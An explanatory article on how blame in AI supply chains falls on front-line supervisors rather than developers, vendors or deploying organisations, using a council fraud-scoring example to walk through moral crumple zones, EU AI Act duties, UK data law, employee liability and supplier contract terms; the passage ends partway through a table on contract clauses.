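# Accountability misplacement in AI supply chains: when duties fall on people who cannot carry them out

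## What does it mean for accountability to be misplaced in an AI supply chain?

Accountability is misplaced when duties, blame or legal liability fall on a party that lacks the practical capacity to prevent a harm, while a party with that capacity bears less or none. "Accountability misplacement" is a descriptive phrase with no settled definition, and researchers discuss the phenomenon under several names, of which "moral crumple zone" is the best known. It matters for artificial intelligence because an AI system rarely comes from a single maker. One company trains a model, another builds a product on it, an organisation buys the product, and one of its employees checks the output. When something goes wrong, that employee is often the easiest party to find.

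### The parties

The developer trains the underlying model. It knows the most about the training data and the model's behaviour in tests, and only it can retrain the model. But it may know little about the products that other companies build on the model.

The terms "provider" and "deployer" come from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The same company can be both developer and provider. When they are separate companies, the provider typically chooses the model, sets the thresholds at which the product raises an alarm, and designs the screen that users see. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. It knows its own cases and staff but usually cannot see the system's inner workings. It decides whether to buy the system, how many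 people will check the results, and how much time they get.

The supervisor is the person the deployer assigns to oversee the system or approve its outputs. A supervisor sees the individual case and controls the decision on it, but often sees and controls little else. The last party is the affected person, who knows their own circumstances better than anyone in the chain but may not know that an AI system was involved in the decision.

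Suppose a council buys a fraud-scoring system from a vendor, who built it on another company's model. The system flags 400 benefit claims a day, and one caseworker must approve or reject all 400 flags in six hours. The model company is the developer, the vendor is the provider, the council is the deployer and the caseworker is the supervisor. One day, the caseworker approves a flag on an honest claim, and the claimant loses the money.

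### Actor and forum

The most widely used definition of accountability comes from the study of public administration. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), summarises it as "the obligation to explain and justify conduct". An actor owes this obligation to a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist. The actor tells the forum what they did, the forum can then ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is only providing information. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined public image, and he counts ombudsmen as forums even though many of them cannot impose sanctions.

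Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but researchers have applied his definition to AI. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses it for everyone who designs, develops or uses an AI system.

The definition is deliberately narrow. Transparency alone does not satisfy it, because the vendor could publish a long manual on its fraud scores without ever having to answer a forum's questions about them. Accountability is also narrower than control, which for Bovens also includes orders, incentives and rules that steer conduct in advance.

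The definition of accountability does not require that the actor could have prevented the harm. The caseworker has a manager who can demand an explanation for the approval, judge it and start disciplinary proceedings, so every element of accountability is present. The vendor may answer to the council only as a seller answers to a customer, and the model company may answer to nobody for this claim. An accountability relationship can therefore be complete but misplaced, and to tell whether it is, one has to look at what each party could have done.

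### Role, cause, capacity and liability

The word "responsible" hides the difference, because it covers several things at once. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated four of them in 1968 with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Deborah Johnson reprints in her encyclopedia article *Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, which is a matter of his role. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, as its cause. Doctors considered him sane and so responsible for his actions, meaning that he had the necessary capacity. The courts then found him criminally and civilly responsible, which is liability. (The captain blamed the winter storms. Storms can be causes too, but they cannot hold a role or pay damages.)

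Hart used "role" loosely. In a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, Karin Boxer recalls his example of two friends on a mountaineering trip who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. Their agreement is enough to create role-responsibility, and a line in a caseworker's job description is certainly enough.

In the captain's case, one man bears all four kinds of responsibility, and few readers will think the courts picked the wrong defendant. In a supply chain, different parties can bear them. The caseworker's role is to catch false flags, but the causes of an error include the model, the vendor's threshold, the council's staffing and the approval itself. Accountability is misplaced if the caseworker is held liable or disciplined because of that role when the capacity to prevent the error lies with the vendor or the council.

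Hart, however, used "capacity" in a psychological sense, to mean the ability to understand what the rules require, reason about it and control one's conduct accordingly. The caseworker has this ability. Johnson's test for blameworthiness, which builds on Hart, asks whether a person had such capacity, did something they were not supposed to do, and thereby caused harm. Her example is a night guard at a bank who forgets to check a door and lets in a burglar. The guard could have walked over and tried the door, but whether the caseworker could have checked the claim properly depends on time, information and authority, none of which is a fact about the caseworker's mind. On a quick reading of the test, which overlooks this difference, both are blameworthy.

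According to Nayfeld's summary in *Criminal Responsibility*, Hart would allow punishment only for people who broke the law, had certain capacities and had a fair opportunity to obey. The fair opportunity condition is the one that bears on supervisors, although Hart wrote it for criminal law and not for workplace discipline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three similar conditions that most accounts of moral blame share: some influence over the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. Its example of weak knowledge resembles the council's situation. Judges in several American states used risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions without fully understanding how the tool produced them, partly because the algorithm was proprietary.

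"Capacity to act" here means this wider notion, which includes knowledge, technical control, time and authority. Legal competence is what the law empowers or obliges a party to do. An organisation can grant one without the other. Cane, in *Role Responsibility* (2016), argues that the role-responsibility of public institutions rests on authority and power, not on physical and mental capacity. If so, a council can make someone a supervisor by memo, but the appointment doesn't ensure that the person can do the job. Cane's argument also suggests checking whether any such post comes with authority. A caseworker who may reject individual flags but may not pause the system or ask the vendor to change a threshold has the duty but little of the power.

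Accountability is misplaced only when liability is separated from fault and some other party was better able to prevent the harm but escaped the burden. Strict liability deliberately separates liability from fault, which is not in itself a misplacement. Under it, a company can owe compensation for a defective product even though, as Johnson notes, it did everything possible to make the product safe.

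### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is the best-known account of how blame ends up with the last human in the chain. Elish, an anthropologist, argues that people may attribute responsibility for an action to a human who had only limited control over the automated system that carried it out. A car's crumple zone deforms in a crash to absorb the force of the impact. Similarly, Elish argues, the human operator in a complex automated system can bear the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails.

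A car's crumple zone protects the human inside, but Elish's central point is that a moral crumple zone "protects the integrity of the technological system" while the operator closest to it takes the blame. The technology keeps its reputation for being faultless, and the operator is treated as the faulty component. The designers and managers who exercise control through the technology also escape attention. Elish observes that "human error" generally refers to the operator's error, not the designer's.

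She insists that this is more than scapegoating, because it can happen without anyone intending it. Her clearest example is how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be judged to have failed. A fraud-scoring system could work the same way. If the vendor's contract describes every score as advice and leaves the decision to council staff, the vendor can supply a wrong score without breaching the contract, and the caseworker is at fault for a wrong approval.

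The idea grew out of historical work. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) studied the arrival of autopilot and cruise control and found that attention stayed on human responsibility even as automation replaced human action. Elish later wrote that control in aviation has spread across people and machines but "responsibility has not scaled accordingly".

Her evidence supports an explanation of how blame is misplaced, but it doesn't show how often this happens. She draws on a few famous accidents, including a nuclear meltdown, an airliner crash and a death involving a self-driving car, and on press coverage of them. She studies public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and leaves aside theories of legal liability. But she argues that these perceptions can influence formal proceedings through accident reports and news coverage, and that people who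 believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

Elish also does not think that every automated system produces a crumple zone. When a radiotherapy machine gave massive overdoses, the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians had almost no way to know that anything was wrong, and the public heard about it only after months of inquiry. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised failures. A wrongly stopped benefit payment rarely attracts such attention, so by her reasoning the caseworker is a less obvious candidate than a pilot, although a caseworker can be disciplined without any publicity.

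Misplacement is also broader than Elish's concept in two ways. First, the wrong party to blame may be an organisation, such as a small council that cannot get test results from its vendor. Second, accountability can be misplaced before any failure, in how a duty is written. For example, *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of the literature on people who direct drone swarms in disasters, describes operators who keep formal responsibility but lose the practical conditions for interrupting the system or dissenting from it.

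### Responsibility gaps and many hands

Misplacement is related to an older idea, the "responsibility gap". The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that this gap is growing because, as computer systems become more complex and people less able to control them directly, it becomes less reasonable to hold any human responsible for what the systems do. Misplacement means that the wrong party takes the blame, whereas a responsibility gap leaves nobody who can properly be blamed.

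An accountability gap and misplaced accountability can occur together. Elish presents the crumple zone as something that may happen after a gap opens, when the operator takes on responsibility that nobody else has taken. The factual difference between the two is whether anyone further up the chain could have prevented the harm. If the vendor could have found the errors by checking its scores against the council's past claims, accountability is misplaced. If no one could have foreseen the error, blaming the caseworker is still unfair, but nobody else deserves the blame more.

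Nguyen and colleagues are more pessimistic about some systems. They argue that certain combinations of actors, technology and institutions leave no one able to answer, however hard people try within the existing arrangement, and that identifying these cases helps to keep accountability from being assigned to actors who cannot meet it. Their example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and an incident in which the person running the agent could not be identified. The council's chain, by contrast, consists of named companies with contracts between them, so there is at least somewhere to start looking for a party who could have acted.

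The "problem of many hands" is a problem of evidence, because when many people contribute to an outcome, an outsider struggles to work out who did what. Bovens, who takes the problem from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, describes an organisation's conduct as often "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also titled *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, reports the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's point that the designer is typically at fault for a bad software system, while the user's act typically causes the harm directly. This adds another difficulty, because someone who looks for the last human act before the harm will usually find the user rather than the designer.

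Many hands is a problem for the forum, which must decide whom to hold to account, and misplacement is one way it can decide wrongly. Bovens sets out four strategies. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, start with the person at the top, pick any member to answer for everyone, or weigh each individual's own contribution. He considers weighing contributions the most morally adequate strategy for punishment, and he finds it hard to justify making one member answer for all. Disciplining the caseworker because the caseworker's name is on the approval is closer to making one person answer for everyone unless someone also weighs what the vendor and the model company contributed, though the manager may believe it is individual accountability. Bovens's strategies were also meant for a single organisation, where superiors can question subordinates, and no chain of command runs from a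 council to the company that trained its vendor's model.

### Several names and no agreed measure

The literature uses several overlapping terms. Elish also mentions "liability sponges", operators who soak up legal blame. Nguyen and colleagues use "accountability sinks", a term from Davies (2024), for structures such as a dense bureaucracy or an opaque algorithm that absorb blame until no one is answerable. This is closer to the responsibility gap than to misplacement. "Scapegoating" refers to the redirection of blame to any convenient target, including the computer. Nissenbaum listed "blaming the computer" among the barriers to accountability in the 1990s. Designers can escape attention this way, as they can with the crumple zone, even though the two look like opposites.

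There is no agreed measure of misplacement. The closest tool is a checklist of 20 questions that Nguyen and colleagues drew from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. They found 17 of its 20 conditions present in OpenClaw. But the checklist is meant to identify situations in which accountability cannot work at all, and they have tried it on only one system. Measuring misplacement would require comparing each party's burden with its capacity to act, and researchers have no common scale for either.

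## What does the law ask of providers, deployers and supervisors?

The EU's AI Act sets out in detail what providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems must do, but it gives the supervisor no duties. If a caseworker faces discipline or a lawsuit over a wrong approval, the grounds come from other laws, mostly national rules on employment, professional conduct, negligence and crime.

### Which systems count, and from when

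Under the Act, a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, Annex III covers some systems that control access to essential public services. The council's fraud score is almost certainly covered, because it helps decide whether people keep a benefit.

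The vendor's system does not escape high-risk status just because it only advises and a person decides. Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only carry out a preparatory task, but never one that profiles people, and scoring individual claimants for fraud is profiling. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, the European Commission takes the view that human involvement does not remove high-risk status. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, as the Commission notes in the draft's section on general principles. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

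The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The lawmakers' main reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

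If a system is already on the market when the duties start, they apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the council bought its fraud-scoring system in 2025 and the vendor makes no significant change to the design, the caseworker could work without the Act's protections for another three and a half years.

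### What the provider must build and disclose

Article 16 (reproduced with the new dates at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the provider's duties. The vendor must make the system meet the Act's technical requirements, run a quality management system, and keep documentation and any logs under its control. Before sale, it must put the system through a conformity assessment, a formal check against those requirements. For most Annex III systems, including this one, the provider carries out that check itself. The vendor must then register the system, correct faults, and prove conformity if a national authority gives reasons for asking.

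Two of the technical requirements directly affect the supervisor. The first, in Article 13 of the amended text that the European Commission publishes online, is that every high-risk system must come with clear instructions for use. The provider must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the deployer can expect, the known or foreseeable circumstances that affect that accuracy, and the risks that may arise even in normal use. It must also describe the oversight measures and the maintenance the system needs.

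Article 13 requires the provider to give the system's performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", and information that helps to explain an output only "where applicable". It also requires the provider to state the system's accuracy metrics, but doesn't prescribe which ones. The choice of metric matters a great deal when fraud is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the system catches 90 of them but also flags 3% of the honest claims. It has classified about 97% of all claims correctly, but 297 of its 387 flags, or 77%, are on honest people. The caseworker needs the 77% figure to judge how sceptical to be of a flag, and cannot work it out from the 97% alone.

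The Act also requires providers to design systems that people can oversee. Under Article 14, a provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must be commensurate with the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The vendor could build a screen that shows which facts raised a claimant's score. Or it could tell staff in the manual to compare each flag with the claim file, which costs the vendor almost nothing and leaves the work to the council.

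Whichever it chooses, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the supervisor has five abilities.

| Ability under Article 14(4) | What it could mean for the caseworker |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing how many flags are usually wrong, and noticing if flags double after an update |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Knowing that people tend to accept a score without checking it |
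| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of fraud or only a high rank |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Rejecting a flag and paying the claim |
| Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | Halting the day's flags when they are plainly wrong |

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system to enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not require supervisors to use them, so a caseworker who overlooks an anomaly has not breached it. Awareness of automation bias is the weakest item in the table, since a person can know about the bias and still give in to it.

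Article 14 sets no limit on how many cases one person may review. The caseworker has six hours for 400 flags, or 54 seconds each, and no other provision sets a numerical limit that would prevent this. The law does set a minimum number of reviewers for systems that identify people remotely by biometric data, such as their faces: at least two suitably qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer may act on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

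### What the deployer must organise

The July 2026 amendment left Article 26, the main list of deployer duties, unchanged. A deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary skill, training, authority and support.

To meet the skill and training requirements, the council's caseworker would need to know the benefit rules and what the scores can and cannot show. The caseworker must also have the authority to at least reject a flag. Article 14 lists stopping the system among the supervisor's abilities, so there is a good argument that someone in the oversight role must be allowed to do that too, though the words "as appropriate" allow the council to reserve the decision for a manager.

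"Support" is the vaguest of the four and matters most to the caseworker's position. It could plausibly include enough time per claim and a technical contact. The council would struggle to argue that 54 seconds per flag amounts to the necessary support. But Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures. The council could cite that freedom to defend its staffing, and a regulator or court would have to decide how far it goes.

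The Act has a separate rule on AI literacy, which already applies and covers all AI systems, but the July amendment weakened it. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they need only take measures to support its development, and they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The Parliament and Council wanted to spare smaller companies a compliance burden. Article 26 will still require that supervisors of high-risk systems have the necessary skill, but until it applies, only the weaker rule covers the caseworker.

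The council must monitor the system while it is in use. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator). After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the authorities and any importer or distributor.

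These rules matter for assigning blame because the caseworker is likely to see problems first. Suppose the system keeps flagging people who have recently changed their name. The caseworker can reject each flag, but the council has the duty to report the pattern and suspend the system. If the council has no way to get a caseworker's warning to someone who can suspend the system, the failure is organisational, regardless of who signed the approvals.

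The council has several other duties:

- It must ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them.
- It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- It must tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them.
- As a public authority, it must check that the system is in the EU database and must not use it if it is missing.

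Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The council must describe the people likely to be affected, the harms they may suffer, how human oversight will work, and what it will do if those harms occur. During this assessment, someone ought to notice that one person has 400 flags a day to handle. The Commission has been collecting feedback on a draft questionnaire to help deployers with the assessment.

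### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can become a provider without developing anything. Under Article 25, an organisation takes on all the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, or if it substantially modifies one and the system remains high-risk. It also takes on these duties if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk.

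The council becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the vendor's product, although a contract can leave the provider's obligations with the vendor. Having the scoring model retrained on the council's past claims may count as a substantial modification, which would also make the council the provider. Changing a system's purpose can have the same effect, and it needs no technical work. If a manager told staff to paste claims into a general-purpose chatbot and ask which ones look fraudulent, the council would have given the chatbot a high-risk purpose and would be responsible for a conformity assessment of a system whose workings it cannot see.

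When a new provider replaces the first provider of a specific AI system, Article 25 of the Act requires the first provider to cooperate closely with the new one. Otherwise, the Act could itself put a duty on a party that cannot carry it out. The July amendment specifies that this cooperation includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

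The first provider has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. (Read literally, this exemption cancels the whole paragraph of the article, including the sentence that releases the first provider from its role, but its closing words show that the target is the duty to cooperate.) The exemption matters most for general-purpose tools. The fraud-scoring vendor could not rely on it, because its product is high-risk from the start. The chatbot company could rely on a clear statement in its terms of use, and the council would then have every provider duty but no right under this article to the information it needs.

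Whether that is unfair depends on what the council knew and could have done. It chose a use that the chatbot company had ruled out, and it could have prevented the harm by not doing so. On those facts, the burden on the council is not misplaced. The argument against the exemption is that the company can easily add a sentence to its terms of use, while it still holds test results that might reveal the danger. The council's staff are in a different position, because an employee whose manager told them to use the chatbot did not choose the tool and probably did not read its terms.

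Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts to have a written agreement specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The July amendment added AI models to the list of parts by name, so the vendor needs such an agreement with the company whose model it built on. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not, even if they release the models under an open-source licence. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

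The amendment also made breaches of the cooperation duty and the written-agreement rule punishable by fines under the Act. But the first provider can still invoke trade secrets and intellectual property when a new provider asks for access. The written agreement is also only between the vendor and its suppliers, so what the council learns about the underlying model depends on what the vendor passes on.

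Real supply chains are also often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles, according to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) proposes a classification that separates companies that fine-tune a model from those that integrate it into a product. Under Article 25, either kind of company could be a provider or only a supplier, depending on what it did and whose name is on the result.

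The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* set out the Commission's plan to publish guidelines on the value chain and on provider and deployer obligations during 2026. Neither set appears to have come out by early December, so phrases such as "necessary support" and "reasonably expected technical access" still lack an official explanation.

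### Human involvement in UK data law

If the council were in Britain, a different rule would apply, and the caseworker's involvement could exempt the council from some duties. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's provisions on automated decisions. A decision is now "solely" automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. An organisation that takes a significant decision about someone in this way must tell the person, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request.

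These safeguards do not apply if a human is meaningfully involved, although general data protection duties remain. So a British council has a reason to add a human review between the score and the decision, and to describe that review as meaningful. Under the AI Act, adding the review would not take the system out of the high-risk class.

The word "meaningful" limits the advantage. When an organisation judges whether human involvement is meaningful, it must consider, among other things, how far it reaches the decision through profiling. If the caseworker approves nearly every flag in under a minute, a claimant could argue that the caseworker's involvement was not meaningful and that the safeguards apply. Like the AI Act, the UK rules place the duties on the organisation, not on the employee who reviews the case.

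### Where the supervisor's personal exposure comes from

The AI Act requires Member States to set penalties for infringements by "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. Fines for breaching provider or deployer duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms. An employee assigned to oversight is not an operator. However, a deployer can be a natural person, so a self-employed professional who uses a high-risk system at work is an operator and holds both the organisation's duties and the supervisor's role.

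Each Member State decides how far its public authorities can be fined. In a country that exempts them, the council might not be fined for understaffing its oversight, but the caseworker could still lose their job.

That job is the most likely source of trouble for the caseworker. Checking flags is assigned work, and an employer can discipline an employee who fails to do it. National employment laws limit this to varying degrees. In Britain, for instance, a tribunal hearing an unfair dismissal claim considers whether the employer acted reasonably. The caseworker could point to the 400 flags, but only after losing the job.

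Professional regulation covers people who need a licence to practise, such as doctors, nurses and lawyers. Their duties are personal, and an employer cannot take them over. A radiologist who approves an AI system's reading of a scan has a licence to lose, while a benefits caseworker usually does not. The American Bar Association's ethics committee advised in 2024 that lawyers who use generative AI are still bound by their duty of competence, and that how much they must check the output depends on the tool and the task.

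Negligence law lets an injured person sue someone who owed them a duty of care and fell below a reasonable standard. Claimants usually sue the employer, which is liable for its employees' negligence at work and is better able to pay. In English law, the employee remains liable too. The House of Lords held in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957) that an employer could recover its losses from a lorry driver whose careless reversing had injured a colleague. German courts protect employees more. A worker who was only slightly negligent pays the employer nothing, and the two share the loss if the negligence was ordinary.

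The council's caseworker has less to fear here than a nurse or a driver. English courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss caused by carelessness, and in *Jones v Department of Employment* (1989) the Court of Appeal held that an official who decided benefit claims owed claimants no duty of care. The claimant's remedy was an appeal against the decision. (Claims against the vendor under product liability law are a separate matter.)

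Criminal law usually requires more serious harm and fault. In England, a supervisor whose carelessness caused a death could be charged with gross negligence manslaughter, but the prosecution would have to prove that the breach of duty was bad enough to be criminal. This risk is far more relevant to people who oversee vehicles, machines and medical equipment than to people who approve fraud flags.

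The AI Act does not create this liability, but it could affect how such cases turn out. A deployer that follows the Act will have logs of the system's operation and, if it is careful, a record that the supervisor was trained on automation bias. If the deployer is also the supervisor's employer, it could use both as evidence that the supervisor knew the risk and approved the flag anyway. The supervisor could cite Article 26 to argue that the employer failed to provide the required authority and support. The employer keeps most of the records relevant to both arguments, so a written complaint about workload could help the supervisor's case.

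## Why do knowledge and control stay higher up the chain?

The council must monitor its fraud-scoring system and suspend it if it endangers people's rights, but companies further up the chain hold much of the information the council needs to decide when to do so. The cause is partly technical, since vendors assemble AI products from services that run on their suppliers' machines. It is also partly commercial, since suppliers keep secrets and write contracts that leave much of the risk with the customer.

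### Models that stay on the supplier's machines

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, trace the problem to a change in how companies sell software. Vendors once delivered a program on a disk, and the buyer ran it. Large AI suppliers now run their models in data centres and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send requests to the model and get answers back without the customer ever holding the model.

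Few organisations can afford to train an advanced model, which takes a great deal of data, computing power and scarce expertise. Connecting a product to an existing model is much cheaper. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of exam-monitoring software for universities that repackages Amazon's facial recognition service. If such a service performs badly on some groups of people, so will the products that rely on it.

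In the council's case, the vendor receives the text of each claim and sends it to the model company, and a score comes back. The vendor cannot change the model, and the model company has little reason to change it for one customer among many. But the vendor has no product without the model. Cobbe and colleagues argue that this unequal dependence gives suppliers power over their customers, including the power to dictate terms.

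### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see its own supply chain. A company generally knows who it deals with directly, and perhaps who those companies deal with, but may know nothing about anyone further away. This applies in both directions along the chain. The council may never have heard of the firm that labelled the model's training data. The model company may not know that a council uses its model to judge benefit claims, because suppliers typically do little to check who their customers are or what they intend.

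This makes risk assessment difficult, because an assessor needs to know both how the developer made the model and how the council uses it. Suppose the council knows that many claimants write to it in a second language. The model company may have measured how often its model misreads such letters, but it doesn't know that these errors affect anyone's rent. The vendor could combine the two facts if it thought to ask. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows or controls enough of both production and use to assess the risks reliably.

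### Secrets, updates and interactions

Companies higher up the chain withhold some information on purpose. Developers keep training data and test results from competitors, and a vendor of fraud-detection software has another good reason for secrecy, because fraudsters who knew the warning signs could avoid them. But the same secrecy can hide the software's weaknesses from a council that uses it.

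A contract can also stop customers from investigating. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read the terms that six chatbot services offered to consumers in the EU in November 2025. Five of the six prohibited reverse engineering and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), both of which outsiders can use to find faults. The French developer Mistral barred customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it, and the AI Act does not yet require deployers to report such incidents.

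Because the model runs on the supplier's machines, the supplier can change it after the customer has tested and bought the product. All six services promised 30 days' notice of changes to their terms but reserved the right to change the service itself without notice, so a customer might not be told about a new model.

A small change in the model can produce many more false flags. Suppose an update made the fraud system wrongly flag 5% of honest claims, up from 3% in the earlier example. The system would still classify about 95% of claims correctly, down from 97%, but it would flag 585 of every 10,000 claims instead of 387, and 85% of the flagged claims would be honest. The caseworker would notice the extra work but could not tell whether fraud had risen or the model had changed.

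Combining components can also cause errors, even when each one works as designed. Suppose one service reads names from claim letters, another compares them with tax records, and the vendor's formula treats a mismatch as a sign of fraud. The system will then flag people who recently married and took a new name. Cobbe and colleagues point out that statistical guarantees for single components may not hold in a combined system, and that a customer who notices a problem may struggle to find its source. In this example, though, the vendor chose the combination and could have tested it on past claims, so interaction errors are sometimes preventable.

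### Who has both knowledge and control?

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) brings several of these mechanisms together in a study of four regulatory systems: the AI Act, data protection law, and the rules for online platforms and for financial services in the UK. The paper's labels differ from the AI Act's, and "deployer" is the most likely to mislead.

| Party in the council example | Term used here | Reed and colleagues' term |
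|---|---|---|
| Model company | Developer | Developer |
| Fraud-scoring vendor | Provider | Deployer |
| Council | Deployer | User |
| Claimant | Affected person | Recipient |

In their account, an organisation in the council's position may not know the risks in its system for three reasons:

- Companies further up the chain may keep what they know to themselves, most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality.
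- Those companies may not know that they have created a risk, because the behaviour of AI systems is hard to foresee.
- The risk may come from the interaction of several companies' technologies and appear only once the council uses the system.

Disclosure rules, such as the AI Act's information duties, can help when a supplier withholds information, but they cannot make it reveal a risk it has not noticed. Testing can uncover some of those risks. If a risk depends on the council's own data, someone may have to run the tests at the council.

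Reed and colleagues also argue, following the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, that no party has both knowledge and control. The vendor adapts the model without fully understanding its limits or each customer's plans, and the council uses the product without knowing the assumptions behind the model or how the safeguards work. Each could in theory obtain the missing information by contract, but confidentiality makes this difficult, and a council cannot easily request a test result if it does not know the test exists. Regulation that focuses only on the council can therefore make it liable for risks it "cannot understand or control".

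The argument is convincing for an AI system as a whole, but it does not hold for every individual error. The council's vendor sells a single-purpose product, knows what kind of organisation will use it, and sets the threshold. The vendor therefore has enough knowledge and control to prevent too many false flags, even though it cannot retrain the model.

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, would still hold organisations like the council primarily responsible, while also holding suppliers to account. They also describe an incentive to stay ignorant, which makes some of the council's ignorance its own fault. An organisation that monitors its system carefully collects evidence that a regulator can use against it, while one that monitors very little can plausibly say it did not know.

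### A few suppliers at the centre

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to measure how far the industry depends on a few companies. They started from 36 major model developers and collected more than 13,000 news articles, press releases, company blogs and other public documents dated from November 2022 to October 2026. They used a language model to extract who supplied, financed or worked with whom. After filtering, this produced a network of 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The team tried to check 50 random entries against their sources. They confirmed 45 in full, could not check four, and found a wrong detail in one.

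The study found that the best-connected 10% of companies accounted for 80% of established ties between companies. The share was about 85% for AI models and 86% for chips and computing power. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had the most supply links. US federal agencies and the US military were among the organisations furthest downstream, so public bodies like the council tend to be near the end of the chain.

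The data also contain chains long enough to cross an accountability horizon. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gained access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, and IBM rents OpenAI's models when its clients' applications need a larger model. Those clients' customers might not know that OpenAI, or even IBM, is involved.

Cen and colleagues also looked for chokepoints, companies whose failure would affect many others. They divided the network into clusters of organisations with many shared connections and counted each company's links to other clusters. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic had the most links to other clusters and the most links overall. A fault or outage at one of them could therefore affect organisations with no obvious connection to one another.

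These figures measure publicly reported relationships, and these are only a rough guide to dependence. A partnership that is little more than a press release can count as much as a contract that a hospital could not do without. The search also began with model developers, so it was likely to find them at the centre. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising. The share of connections held by the best-connected 10% of companies has tended to rise, as has a general index of inequality. But the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same degree of concentration has also tended to rise, which taken alone suggests that connections are spreading out.

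### How contracts pass the risk down

Because so many customers rely on so few suppliers, the suppliers can largely write the contracts. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined the online terms of 86 products, collected between January and May 2025, and found four kinds of clause in nearly all of them.

| Clause | What it does | Share of the 86 products |
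|---|---|---|
| Warranty exclusion | Excludes or limits promises that the product will work properly | 98% |
| Unilateral change | Lets one party, nearly always the supplier, change the terms without the other's agreement | 97% |
| Indemnity | Makes the user cover the supplier's losses, for example when someone else sues the supplier | 87% |
| Negligence waiver | Says that the user gives up claims based on the supplier's carelessness | 85% |

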